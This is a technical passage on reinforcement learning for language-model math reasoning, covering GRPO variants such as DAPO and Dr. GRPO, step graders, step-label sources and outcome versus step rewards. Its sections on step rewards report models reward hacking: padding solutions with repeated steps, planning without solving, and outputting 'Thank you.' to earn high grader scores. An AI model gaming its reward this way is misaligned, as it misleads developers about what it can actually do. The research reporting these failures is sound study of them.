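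Also, training directly affects only the calculations that appear in sampled solutions. A model that does arithmetic with a collection of rough heuristics may learn the right answer to 47 × 6 and still get another product wrong.

R1-Zero was still unreliable on some problems after this training. Majority voting added almost nine points to its AIME score, so there were problems where the model reached the right answer more often than any other but still regularly missed it.

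### From 30% to 50% on the same base model

DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME 2024 by running reinforcement learning on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Yu and colleagues tried to reproduce this result but reached only 30% with ordinary GRPO. They then made five changes, one after another, and the resulting method, DAPO, reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

| Change, added to those above it | Problem it addresses | AIME 2024 |
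|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | | 30% |
| Ignore solutions cut off by the length limit | Penalties for sound but long reasoning | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping bound | Shrinking diversity | 38% |
| Penalise length gradually near the limit | Excessive length | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | Long, low-quality solutions | 42% |
| Replace groups without contrast | Questions that teach nothing | 50% |

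DAPO trained on 17,000 problems and avoided many checker errors by rewriting the questions so that every answer was an integer. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new question asked the model to write that answer as k − m√n and give k + m + n, which is 19.

The scores are averaged over 32 attempts per problem, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and each gain depends on the changes made before it. Gains of one or two points are therefore weak evidence that any single change helps. The eight-point gain from the last change is much stronger evidence.

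### Shrinking diversity

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and is zero when one token has all the probability. In their first runs, Yu and colleagues saw entropy fall quickly, until the solutions in some groups were nearly identical. Such groups are unlikely to contain a new method.

Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to clipping. With ε at 0.2, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. A token at 0.9 can therefore rise to 1, but the push on a token at 0.01 stops at 0.012. In their runs, the tokens that hit the upper bound had low probabilities, below 0.2 on average. They raised the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 but left the lower one at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push unlikely tokens down to almost nothing. If a token stopped exactly at the upper bound in every round of sampling,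 it would need 22 rounds to get from 0.01 to 0.5 with the old bound and 16 with the new one. After the change, entropy rose slowly instead of collapsing.

DeepSeek had gone much further, setting ε to 10 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. A token could therefore become eleven times as likely before clipping took effect, and the lower bound, 1 − 10, never applied because a probability ratio can't be negative. *DeepSeek-R1* states that low values of ε block the updates for many tokens and that high values can make training unstable.

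Yu and colleagues associate very high entropy with gibberish and repetition, and they recommend monitoring entropy together with solution length and accuracy on separate validation questions. Training reward is a poor guide by itself, because in their runs its final value often correlated only weakly with validation accuracy.

### Growing length

The factor 1/T_i in the GRPO objective divides each solution's advantage among its tokens. In the group of eight, a wrong solution with 100 tokens gets a penalty of 0.0058 per token, while one with 1,000 tokens gets 0.00058. The factor therefore favours longer solutions among the wrong ones and shorter solutions among the correct ones.

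Liu and colleagues argue that this bias explains some of the growth in length that others had taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. *DAPO* similarly reports that very long samples often contained gibberish that the averaging failed to penalize. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation, finding that training on both correct and incorrect solutions produced longer outputs than training on correct ones only.

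The typical sign of this bias in training curves is that length keeps rising after the reward has levelled off. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by T_i, and does not divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, solutions still grew longer as the reward rose, but the later growth largely stopped. Wrong answers were much shorter than with GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Both real gains in reasoning and the bias therefore seem to lengthen solutions. It is uncertain how much the bias lengthened R1-Zero's solutions, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length.

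Liu and colleagues found the same problem in PPO code as in GRPO. All five widely used open-source implementations of PPO they checked divided by the solution's length, although the PPO formula does not. They suspect that the division comes from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text fills a window of the same size.

*DAPO* fixes this differently, by dividing the sum over all tokens in the group by the number of tokens, so that each token has the same weight whether its solution is long or short. Solutions that hit the length limit normally count as failures, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Yu and colleagues found that leaving them out of the update made training much more stable. They then added a gradual penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480, so a solution with 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

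### Groups without contrast

As a model improves, all of its sampled answers are correct for more and more questions. Yu and colleagues saw the share of these questions rise throughout training, so fewer groups contributed to each update and the updates became noisier. Their method, dynamic sampling, replaces groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, like the online filters in the section on choosing problems.

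*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the extra sampling requires more computation. In the *DAPO* runs, it hardly changed the total training time, because a few very long solutions took up most of the sampling time anyway and the model needed fewer steps to reach the same accuracy. Dynamic sampling does not solve the problem of rare errors, because it usually discards questions on which the model fails 1% of the time.

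Groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong can also do harm if the reward includes something besides correctness. *EFRame* (2025) points out that differences in length or format then determine the advantages. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and one earns a bonus of 0.01 for being short. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so this answer gets an advantage of +2.65, more than a correct answer got in the group with two successes. *DAPO* also has a length penalty but avoids this problem by filtering groups on correctness alone.

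### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues describe dividing by the standard deviation as a second bias, because it gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. If one of eight solutions is correct, its reward is 0.875 above the mean, and the division turns this into +2.65. If four are correct, each of their rewards is 0.5 above the mean and becomes +1. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO when the easiest questions seem to dominate the updates.

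Even so, the largest updates overall go to questions with half their solutions correct, not to the extreme questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a question's update grows with the standard deviation σ under GRPO and with σ² under Dr. GRPO, and both are largest at that point. With one correct solution out of eight, the update is 66% of the maximum under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO.

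Choosing between them therefore means choosing which questions to favour. The same work simulated training on 6,000 questions with realistic starting difficulties. Under GRPO, questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% accounted for 17% of the total update, and the hardest quarter of the questions reached an average success rate of 99%. Removing the division slowed progress on these questions relative to the others. Each question in the simulation had its own parameter, so progress on one could not affect another, whereas in a real model it can. The extra weight on hard questions also makes false acceptances by the checker more harmful, for the reason given in the previous section.

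### How gains scale with computation

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate on held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions:

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the computation spent, R_0 is the starting success rate, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With R_0 = 30%, R_max = 60% and B = 1, the model reaches 45% at C_mid, 50% at twice that amount and 54% at four times. The curve separates changes that raise the ceiling from those that only reach it sooner, which a comparison after a fixed number of steps can easily confuse.

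The study used more than 400,000 GPU hours. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), model size mattered most. A much larger model outperformed one with 8 billion parameters while using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning computation.

Estimating the ceiling takes a long training run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the curve usually flattens only at a late stage that most runs never reach. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of computation fits just as well, and both explained more than 99% of the variation on average. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation already used, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Because the straight line has no ceiling, a good fit to a short run cannot show where progress will stop.

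The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) derives a scaling law for how pretraining compute affects later learning from rewards. In a smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B but helped much more after extra pretraining on mathematical text.

A low starting score can also exaggerate how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks when given just the question, but only 7.9% with the prompt that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. After reinforcement learning, the model reached about 40% either way. The gain was therefore about 7 points with the question alone and about 32 with the R1-Zero prompt, but much of the larger gain only made up for a badly suited prompt.

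### Giving tokens unequal credit

Recent work tries to give the tokens that matter more of the credit or blame without training a separate grader. Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, measure how strongly the final answer depends on each earlier token. A model reads each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Let e_t be the embedding of token t, and let L_ans be the next-token loss on the tokens of the model's final answer only. The sensitivity of the answer to token t is

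s_t = ‖ (∂L_ans / ∂e_t) ⊙ e_t ‖

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and the bars give the length of the resulting vector. This takes one extra pass forward and backward through the network for each solution. The program takes the logarithm of each s_t and converts it into a weight with an average of about 1, limited to the range from 0.5 to 5. It then multiplies the solution's advantage by the weight of each token. A token whose log-sensitivity is one standard deviation above average gets a weight of 1.5.

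Pala and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and report that GRAIL beat GRPO by 3.60 points on average across six mathematics benchmarks. The weights seem most useful in wrong solutions, where the middle of the reasoning received higher weights than it did in correct solutions. Pala and colleagues suggest that these high weights mark where the reasoning failed.

The reported gain is probably too high, because the main results for the two Qwen3 models match the version that applies the weights only to wrong solutions, and that version scored best on the test benchmarks.

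| Where the weights apply | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | 55.2% | 57.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| All solutions | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| Wrong solutions only | 58.9% | 62.0% |

When the weights are applied to all solutions, the larger model gains 1.1 points instead of 4.3. The published settings list a single random seed, and the evaluation used three samples per problem. Pala and colleagues report a very small p-value for the overall improvement, but their statistical test compares scores across models and benchmarks and does not show how much the scores would vary if training were repeated.

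Sensitivity also doesn't identify errors. In the slipped solution, the final answer 1682 depends on both the correct 1410 and the wrong 272, so both could get high weights and a larger penalty. Telling them apart requires comparing the solution with others or judging the step itself.

Yoon and colleagues also change the weights, but they do so by restoring part of the product that GRPO treats as 1. Their method multiplies each token's term by the ratios of the next N − 1 tokens, so a token counts for more if training has also made the text that follows it more likely. Setting N to 1 gives the ordinary objective, and setting it to the length of the solution gives the exact one. A larger N reduces the approximation error, but the noise can grow exponentially, so an intermediate value should work best. On reasoning benchmarks, the method matched or beat GRPO, and the extra weight fell mostly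 on tokens related to reasoning.

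## Building a grader that scores individual steps

A step grader is a trained model that judges each step of a solution, so it can mark "47 × 6 = 272" as wrong and "47 × 30 = 1410" as correct. Step graders developed from graders of whole solutions, which are easier to train.

### Graders of whole solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes how to train a whole-solution grader, using a method similar to that of Cobbe and colleagues (2021). A model samples a fixed number of solutions to each training problem (100 in the largest experiment). A checker labels each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and the grader, itself a language model, learns to predict the label. Its prediction at the last token is the solution's score. No person has to label anything, but a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, such as 1400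 + 292 = 1692, is also labeled right, so the grader learns to approve some bad reasoning.

Developers often use a grader for best-of-N, where they sample N solutions and keep the one with the highest score. Majority voting needs no grader and takes the most common final answer. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. The table shows five solutions to 47 × 36.

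| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1682 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1692 | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

Majority voting picks 1682 here, while the other two methods pick the correct 1692.

Majority voting is hard to beat. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, report that a step grader raised Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 51% to 69.4%, using weighted voting over 64 samples. But plain majority voting over 64 samples reached 67.2%, so the grader added only about two points.

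The samples usually contain many more right answers than a grader finds. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem and compared several graders built on a 3-billion-parameter model.

| How the answer was chosen | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 46.2% | 44.8% |
| Whole-solution grader | 51.6% | 49.2% |
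| Ordinary step grader | 54.2% | 54.6% |
| Perfect choice | 73.8% | 90.2% |

Drawing 16 times as many samples would have solved another 16% of the problems with a perfect grader, but with the real graders, results barely improved or got worse. Better graders would therefore help more here than more samples.

### What a step grader predicts

After each step, a step grader predicts whether the work so far is correct. Lightman and colleagues first trained the model that writes the solutions to put each step on its own line. After the last token of a step, the grader predicts one more token, which stands for "correct" or "incorrect". Developers can therefore train it with ordinary next-token prediction code, and a single pass over a solution gives the scores for all its steps. If c_k is the label of step k and p_k is the probability that the grader gives to "correct", the loss for that step is

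−c_k log p_k − (1 − c_k) log(1 − p_k)

It is lowest when p_k equals c_k, which also works for labels between 0 and 1.

Some newer graders write a critique of the step before giving a verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls these generative graders. The graders take the score from the probability of the word "yes" or "no" at the end of the critique. Writing a critique takes more computation than scoring the step in a single pass, but it lets the grader redo a calculation before judging it.

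The harder problem is getting the labels. The table compares four sources.

| Source of step labels | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| People | Expert time | Missed mistakes, unclear cases |
| Sampled continuations | Many extra solutions, and a stored answer | Confusing wrong steps with hard problems |
| Another model | Running a strong model on every solution | The labelling model's own blind spots |
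| Rules | Designing the rules and a fixed format | No judgement on anything the rules leave out |

### Human labels

The best-known set of human labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected and released at OpenAI. It contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, or about 11 labels per solution. A version of GPT-4 generated the solutions. People labeled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful.

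The training labels stop at the first mistake, so for a wrong solution they add only the location of that mistake to what a final-answer label provides. Stopping there also limits the labeling work, and labelers don't have to decide whether a step like "1410 + 272 = 1682" counts as correct when it comes after a mistake.

Lightman and colleagues mostly showed people "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, because obvious errors would have improved the grader little. These solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the best grader available at the time, so that grader must have scored at least one step incorrectly. The researchers retrained the grader several times during the project and used each new version to choose more solutions.

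Testing this strategy with people would have cost too much, so they used their largest grader to label solutions for smaller ones. About 80% of the chosen solutions were convincing wrong answers, and the rest were the most convincing of the remaining solutions. They estimate that choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones. Retraining the small grader that chose the solutions made the process unstable and brought no gain, although it should have helped further.

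Even careful human labels contain errors. Shao and colleagues report in *DeepSeekMath* that about 20% of PRM800K's annotations are wrong. The dataset also includes 4,500 problems from the MATH test set, so only the remaining 500, now known as MATH-500, are suitable for testing a grader trained on PRM800K.

### Labels from sampled continuations

A program can label steps without human annotators if the problem has a stored answer. It cuts the solution off after a step and has a model finish it several times. The step's label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. Luo and colleagues sample eight continuations, so if five succeed, the label is 5/8 = 0.625. They trace the method to two earlier projects, Math-Shepherd and MiPS.

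The fraction of continuations that succeed estimates the chance of success from that step on, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a model writes "47 × 6 = 272" but corrects the error in 10% of its continuations. At least one of eight continuations will then succeed 57% of the time, which gives the wrong step a positive label. A correct step in a very hard problem can have the same 10% chance of success, so all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time and the step will get 0. Eight samples also give only a rough estimate, since a label of 0.625 has a standard error of about 0.17.

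Math-Shepherd turns the share of continuations that succeed into a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Luo and colleagues got better results by training their grader on the share itself. On a small test set, it judged 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% when they trained it on hard labels. They also removed questions that were much too easy or too hard for the model, which reduces both kinds of error.

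The main drawback is the amount of computation. Testing every step of a 16-step solution takes 128 continuations. Luo and colleagues instead use binary search, starting at the midpoint. If any continuation from there succeeds, they look for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. Four such tests, or 32 continuations, find the error, although one misleading test can send the search into the wrong half. They also search the continuations for errors. With the same amount of computation, their method produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step.

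Their grader did slightly better in weighted voting with Gemini Pro than one trained on PRM800K (69.4% against 67.6%). This is weak evidence that automatic labels are better than human ones, because a grader probably does best on solutions like those it trained on, and Gemini wrote the solutions behind the automatic labels while GPT-4 wrote those in PRM800K.

### Labels from another model

A strong language model can also label steps when prompted. In *PRISM* (2026), the prompt instructs the model to act as a strict auditor and find the earliest mistake. The model gives each step +1, 0 or −1, with 0 for correct steps that do not advance the solution. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1, so "1410 + 272 = 1682" would count as wrong here even though the addition is correct.

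Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, instead insert arithmetic slips and other mistakes into existing solutions, so they know where each error is. A strong teacher model then writes an analysis of each step for the grader to imitate. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than those models make naturally, and the project adds a second stage of training on difficult cases from PRM800K.

Developers can combine sources of labels to reduce errors. Zheng and colleagues describe ActPRM, which uses human labels only when the automatic signals are uncertain. They also list Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which filters its labels by consensus.

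### Steps that rules can check

In some fields, experts have already written down the steps a judgement should follow. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) uses such steps to train a model to assess risk of bias, the chance that a medical trial's design distorted its results. For randomisation, the model answers a fixed series of questions, such as whether the paper reports how patients were assigned and whether anyone could have predicted the assignments. A published decision tree turns the answers into a rating of low, moderate or high risk.

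The reward adds points for asking the right question at each step, for answering it correctly, and for the final rating. Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on several versions of this reward. The table shows results on their main test set. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms and weights each risk rating equally.

| Reward in training | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
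| None (original model) | 32.9% | 31.6 |
| Final rating | 81.5% | 70.2 |
| Final rating and a general model's step scores | 78.2% | 56.1 |
| Final rating and a medical step grader | 76.8% | 53.4 |
| Final rating and rule-checked steps | 87.9% | 76.7 |
| Rule-checked steps alone | 40.2% | 35.3 |

In the results of *Beyond Outcome Verification*, adding scores from either learned grader made the model worse than rewarding the final rating alone, although the paper's text states the opposite. The rule-checked rewards helped, and the model's final rating followed from its steps in 89.5% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The gains were smaller on two other test sets, where macro-F1 rose from 58.0 to 58.5 and from 45.1 to 47.2.

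The checks also depend on a language model, since a program compares the model's answers with reference answers, and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the references for the individual steps. Persuasive wording can't affect the program's grading, but a wrong reference can still make it grade a step incorrectly.

Formal proofs avoid this problem because a proof checker can test each step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* uses these checks as step rewards inside GRPO and reports better results than with final-result rewards in most settings. Planning problems also have exact rules, and *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses those rules to build sets of step labels.

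### Combining step scores into one

Best-of-N needs a single score for each solution, so the step scores have to be combined. Suppose a grader gives three steps 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives 0.37. Taking the minimum gives 0.40.

The product of the step scores falls as solutions get longer, even when every step scores highly. Ten steps at 0.97 each give 0.74, and twenty give 0.54. The minimum is 0.97 in both cases, but it reflects only the weakest step. Luo and colleagues cite a comparison by Lightman and colleagues in which the choice between product and minimum made little difference.

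The meaning of the product of the step scores depends on how the steps were labeled. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Scores trained on continuations already estimate the chance of final success, so their product is not a probability of success. For example, a solution whose chance of success stays at 60% over three steps would have three scores of 0.6, but their product is only 0.22. The product can still rank solutions well.

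### Step rewards inside GRPO

The step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* gives a reward at the end of each step instead of one for the whole solution. Write r_i,k for the grader's score for step k of solution i. The program collects the scores of every step in the whole group, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards:

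A_i,t = Σ_k (r_i,k − mean) / (standard deviation), over all steps k that end at or after token t

Suppose a group has just two solutions to 47 × 36. The correct one has scores of 1, 1, 1, 1, and the one with the carry slip has scores of 1, 1, 0, 1. Across all eight scores, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so a score of 1 becomes +0.38 and a score of 0 becomes −2.65.

| Step | Advantage in the correct solution | Advantage in the slipped solution |
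|---|---|---|
| 1. 47 × 36 = 47 × 30 + 47 × 6 | +1.51 | −1.51 |
| 2. 47 × 30 = 1410 | +1.13 | −1.89 |
| 3. 47 × 6 = 282 or 272 | +0.76 | −2.27 |
| 4. 1410 + 282 = 1692 or 1410 + 272 = 1682 | +0.38 | +0.38 |

The wrong step gets the largest penalty, as it should. But the correct steps before it also get negative advantages, because each step's advantage includes the rewards of all later steps. Step 1's two advantages cancel out, while step 2 is slightly discouraged overall even though it is correct both times. In *DeepSeekMath*'s experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, scoring each step still beat giving one reward per solution.

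### How extra steps can earn reward

Summing step scores encourages the model to write more steps. If the correct solution above repeats "47 × 30 = 1410" ten more times before the final sum, and each repetition scores 1, the advantage of its first step rises from 1.51 to 3.40, even though the repetitions don't improve the solution.

Models do learn to exploit this. When Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained a model on an ordinary step grader's scores, the reward rose quickly while the solutions became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used a grader that gave higher scores to planning steps than to steps that did the actual work, and the model learned to plan without solving the problem. Training collapsed after 25 training steps, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had fallen to about 30%, below the original model's 39.5%.

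One simple fix caps each step's score at zero, so that wrong steps lose points and correct ones earn nothing. Another sets the maximum total in advance. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses rules to check specific claims in the reasoning and gives those claims weights that add up to 1, so extra text cannot raise the maximum.

Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. In practice, they transform the scores and leave the rest of the training code as it is:

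r'_k = r_k × exp(−r_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / τ)

At the paper's setting of τ = 0.1, the scores 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 become 0.003, 0.004 and 0.397. The lowest score makes up nearly all of the total, so adding more good steps barely changes it.

With this change, step scores alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 39.5% to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for checked final answers. Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Combining step scores with checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but almost all of that last gain comes from nine more correct answers on one competition set of 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45% and 46%.

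When the model had no checked answers to learn from, the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the model began to write "Thank you." or nothing at all, and the grader gave these responses high scores. The grader processes text from left to right, so its score for a harmless first line cannot reflect that no solution follows. Providing checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this. The way the program computes the average for comparison can also create a loophole. When Cheng and colleagues used the average score per step, solutions with fewer steps had an advantage, and the model learned to write everything as one long step.

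### Rewards for progress

A reward can also measure how much a step changes the prospects of the whole solution. Let S_k be the estimated probability that the solution is still on course after step k, with S_0 = 1. The reward for step k is

r_k = log S_k − log S_(k−1)

When we add these up, the terms in the middle cancel and the total is log S_K, where K is the last step. Splitting one step into five therefore doesn't change the total unless it changes the final estimate.

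Zhang, Shan and colleagues train a grader to predict h_k, the probability that step k makes the first fatal error given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the first k steps are all sound is then S_k = S_(k−1) × (1 − h_k). The reward for step k is log(1 − h_k), which is never above zero. If 1 − h_k is 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 for three steps, the rewards are −0.02, −0.05 and −0.92. They add up to −0.99, the logarithm of 0.37, which is the product of the three probabilities.

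They tested the method by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows averages calculated from their results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step grader | 36.9% |
| Step grader with the minimum | 42.2% |
| Checked final answers | 43.7% |
| Progress rewards | 48.5% |
| Progress rewards and checked final answers | 49.7% |

The progress rewards did not lead to the repetitive text that ordinary step scores had produced. Three of the six benchmarks are small competition sets, so the exact differences are uncertain. On AIME 2024, for example, adding checked answers to the progress rewards lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

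Zhang, Shan and colleagues justify the method with a theorem on reward shaping, which states that adding such differences to a reward does not change which behaviour is best. The theorem assumes an original reward, though, and without checked answers there is none. The model then maximises the grader's estimate of success, and cancelling the middle terms does not help if that estimate is wrong.

*GRPO-VPS* measures progress without a separate grader. It divides a solution into segments and tracks the probability that the model being trained assigns to the correct answer after each one. This requires a reference answer for each problem but no step labels.

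### How well graders find errors

ProcessBench is the most common test of step graders in recent work. It gives the grader a mathematics problem and a written solution, and the grader has to identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. As *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) explains, a grader that outputs probabilities can point to the first step that scores below 0.5. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

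F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b is the accuracy on correct solutions. A grader that approves everything has b = 100% but a = 0, so its F1 is 0. The Math-Shepherd grader comes close to this on school word problems, with 91.7% on correct solutions but only 32.4% on wrong ones, for an F1 of 47.9.

The table shows F1 scores that Zhang, Jiao and colleagues published in November 2026. The average covers four problem sets, including GSM8K, which has the easiest problems, and Omni-MATH, which has olympiad problems.

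| Grader | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B (continuation labels) | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B (PRM800K labels) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B (writes a critique first) | 73.7 | 73.8 | 74.3 |
| GPRM, 14B (also reads later steps) | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini (general model with a prompt) | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Graders that write a critique are much better on hard problems than those that give a score immediately. The comparison between label sources is less clear, because the graders also differ in their base models and amounts of data. *GPRM*'s abstract reports a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines, which matches its lead over a grader called R-PRM. GenPRM is only 1.5 points behind GPRM, with half as many parameters.

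No specialised grader in the comparison came close to o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024. All the general models tested date from that year, so current ones may be better. But running a reasoning model on every step of every training sample takes a lot of compute, which is one reason to train smaller graders. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that a grader can outperform the model that supplies its training signal. Its grader, trained without human step labels, beat a prompted language model by 8 to 14 F1 points, depending on the part of ProcessBench.

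*GPRM* reads the rest of the solution and its own judgments of earlier steps before it judges a step. In one test, a version without access to later steps flagged the wrong step in 37.6% of cases, and adding those steps cut this to 15.7%. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to detours that look like errors until the solution uses them. Reading ahead requires no extra generation in best-of-N, where every solution is already complete. When a grader guides a search step by step, the model must first finish each candidate solution.

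Graders' rankings depend on the test. On PRMBench, which covers nine finer categories, including redundant steps and missing conditions, GPRM scores 74.6 and o1-mini scores 68.8. Outside mathematics, VisualProcessBench tests reasoning about images with 26,950 human step labels on 2,866 samples, according to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026). In logs of AI agents, the 14-billion-parameter GPRM found the earliest wrong step in 54% of cases, compared with 45% for the best method based on GPT-4.1. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues test whether graders notice wrong derivations behind correct final answers.

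A grader can score well on these benchmarks and still be unsafe to train against. The grader that Cheng and colleagues used had an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the best published grader they compared it with, yet it gave high scores to "Thank you." Benchmark solutions are genuine attempts at a problem, but a model in training keeps adjusting its output in response to the grader's scores and can end up writing text unlike anything in the benchmark.

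## Deciding between final-answer rewards and step rewards

Three experiments directly compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps, but each varied something different. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) varied both the training of the model that writes solutions and the grader that picks among them. Lightman and colleagues varied only the grader. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) varied only the reward during reinforcement learning.

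### Right answers with wrong steps

Trace error measures how often a solution with a correct final answer contains at least one wrong step. One of Uesato and colleagues' examples asks how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly answered 12, but one of its steps reads "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

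Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. One version started from five worked examples and learned from its own solutions that reached the correct final answer, as in STaR. Another imitated the human-written solutions in the dataset. They count this as step-based training because the model learns from every step, although it gets no separate reward for each one. They also trained two graders, one on final answers and one on human step labels, and trained further versions of the model to imitate the solutions or steps that a grader scored highest.

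At test time, each system sampled 96 solutions per question and chose one by majority vote or with a grader. To measure trace error, human raters read 200 solutions with correct final answers from each system. In the table, the low end of each range counts only solutions in which both raters found an error, and the high end counts those in which either did.

| Training | Choice among 96 samples | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
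|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers, from five examples | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Final answers, from five examples | Final-answer grader | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Imitation | Final-answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3%) |
| Imitation, then final answers | Final-answer grader | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9%) |
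| Final-answer grader's scores, from five examples | Final-answer grader | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
| Imitation, then final-answer grader's scores | Final-answer grader | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8%) |
| Imitation, then step grader's scores | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

The first two rows have similar rates of wrong final answers, but trace error is much higher after final-answer training. Uesato and colleagues conclude that low trace error requires step-based feedback or a grader that imitates it. Their lowest trace error from training directly on final answers was 12.4%, compared with 3.8% for their best step-based method.

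That comparison leaves out the fifth row, a model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers. Its trace error was only 3.7% when a grader chose its solutions but 12.1% with majority voting, so most of the improvement came from the grader's choice. The 12.4% figure describes a model that had seen only five human solutions, and final-answer training does not necessarily ruin a model's reasoning if it starts with good steps.

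The gap between 12.4% and 3.8% is very unlikely to come from chance in which solutions were among the 200 people read. Disagreement between raters is the bigger problem, because the two ranges overlap. The difference between 3.4% and 3.8% is less than one solution in 200, so training on the step grader's scores had no measurable advantage over training on the final-answer grader's.

A grader trained only on final answers did well because it learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the grader than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

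The amount of supervision also differed. A final answer takes one to four tokens per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. The step grader needed human labels on 1,560 solutions. It started from the final-answer grader's parameters, so it had learned from both kinds of label.

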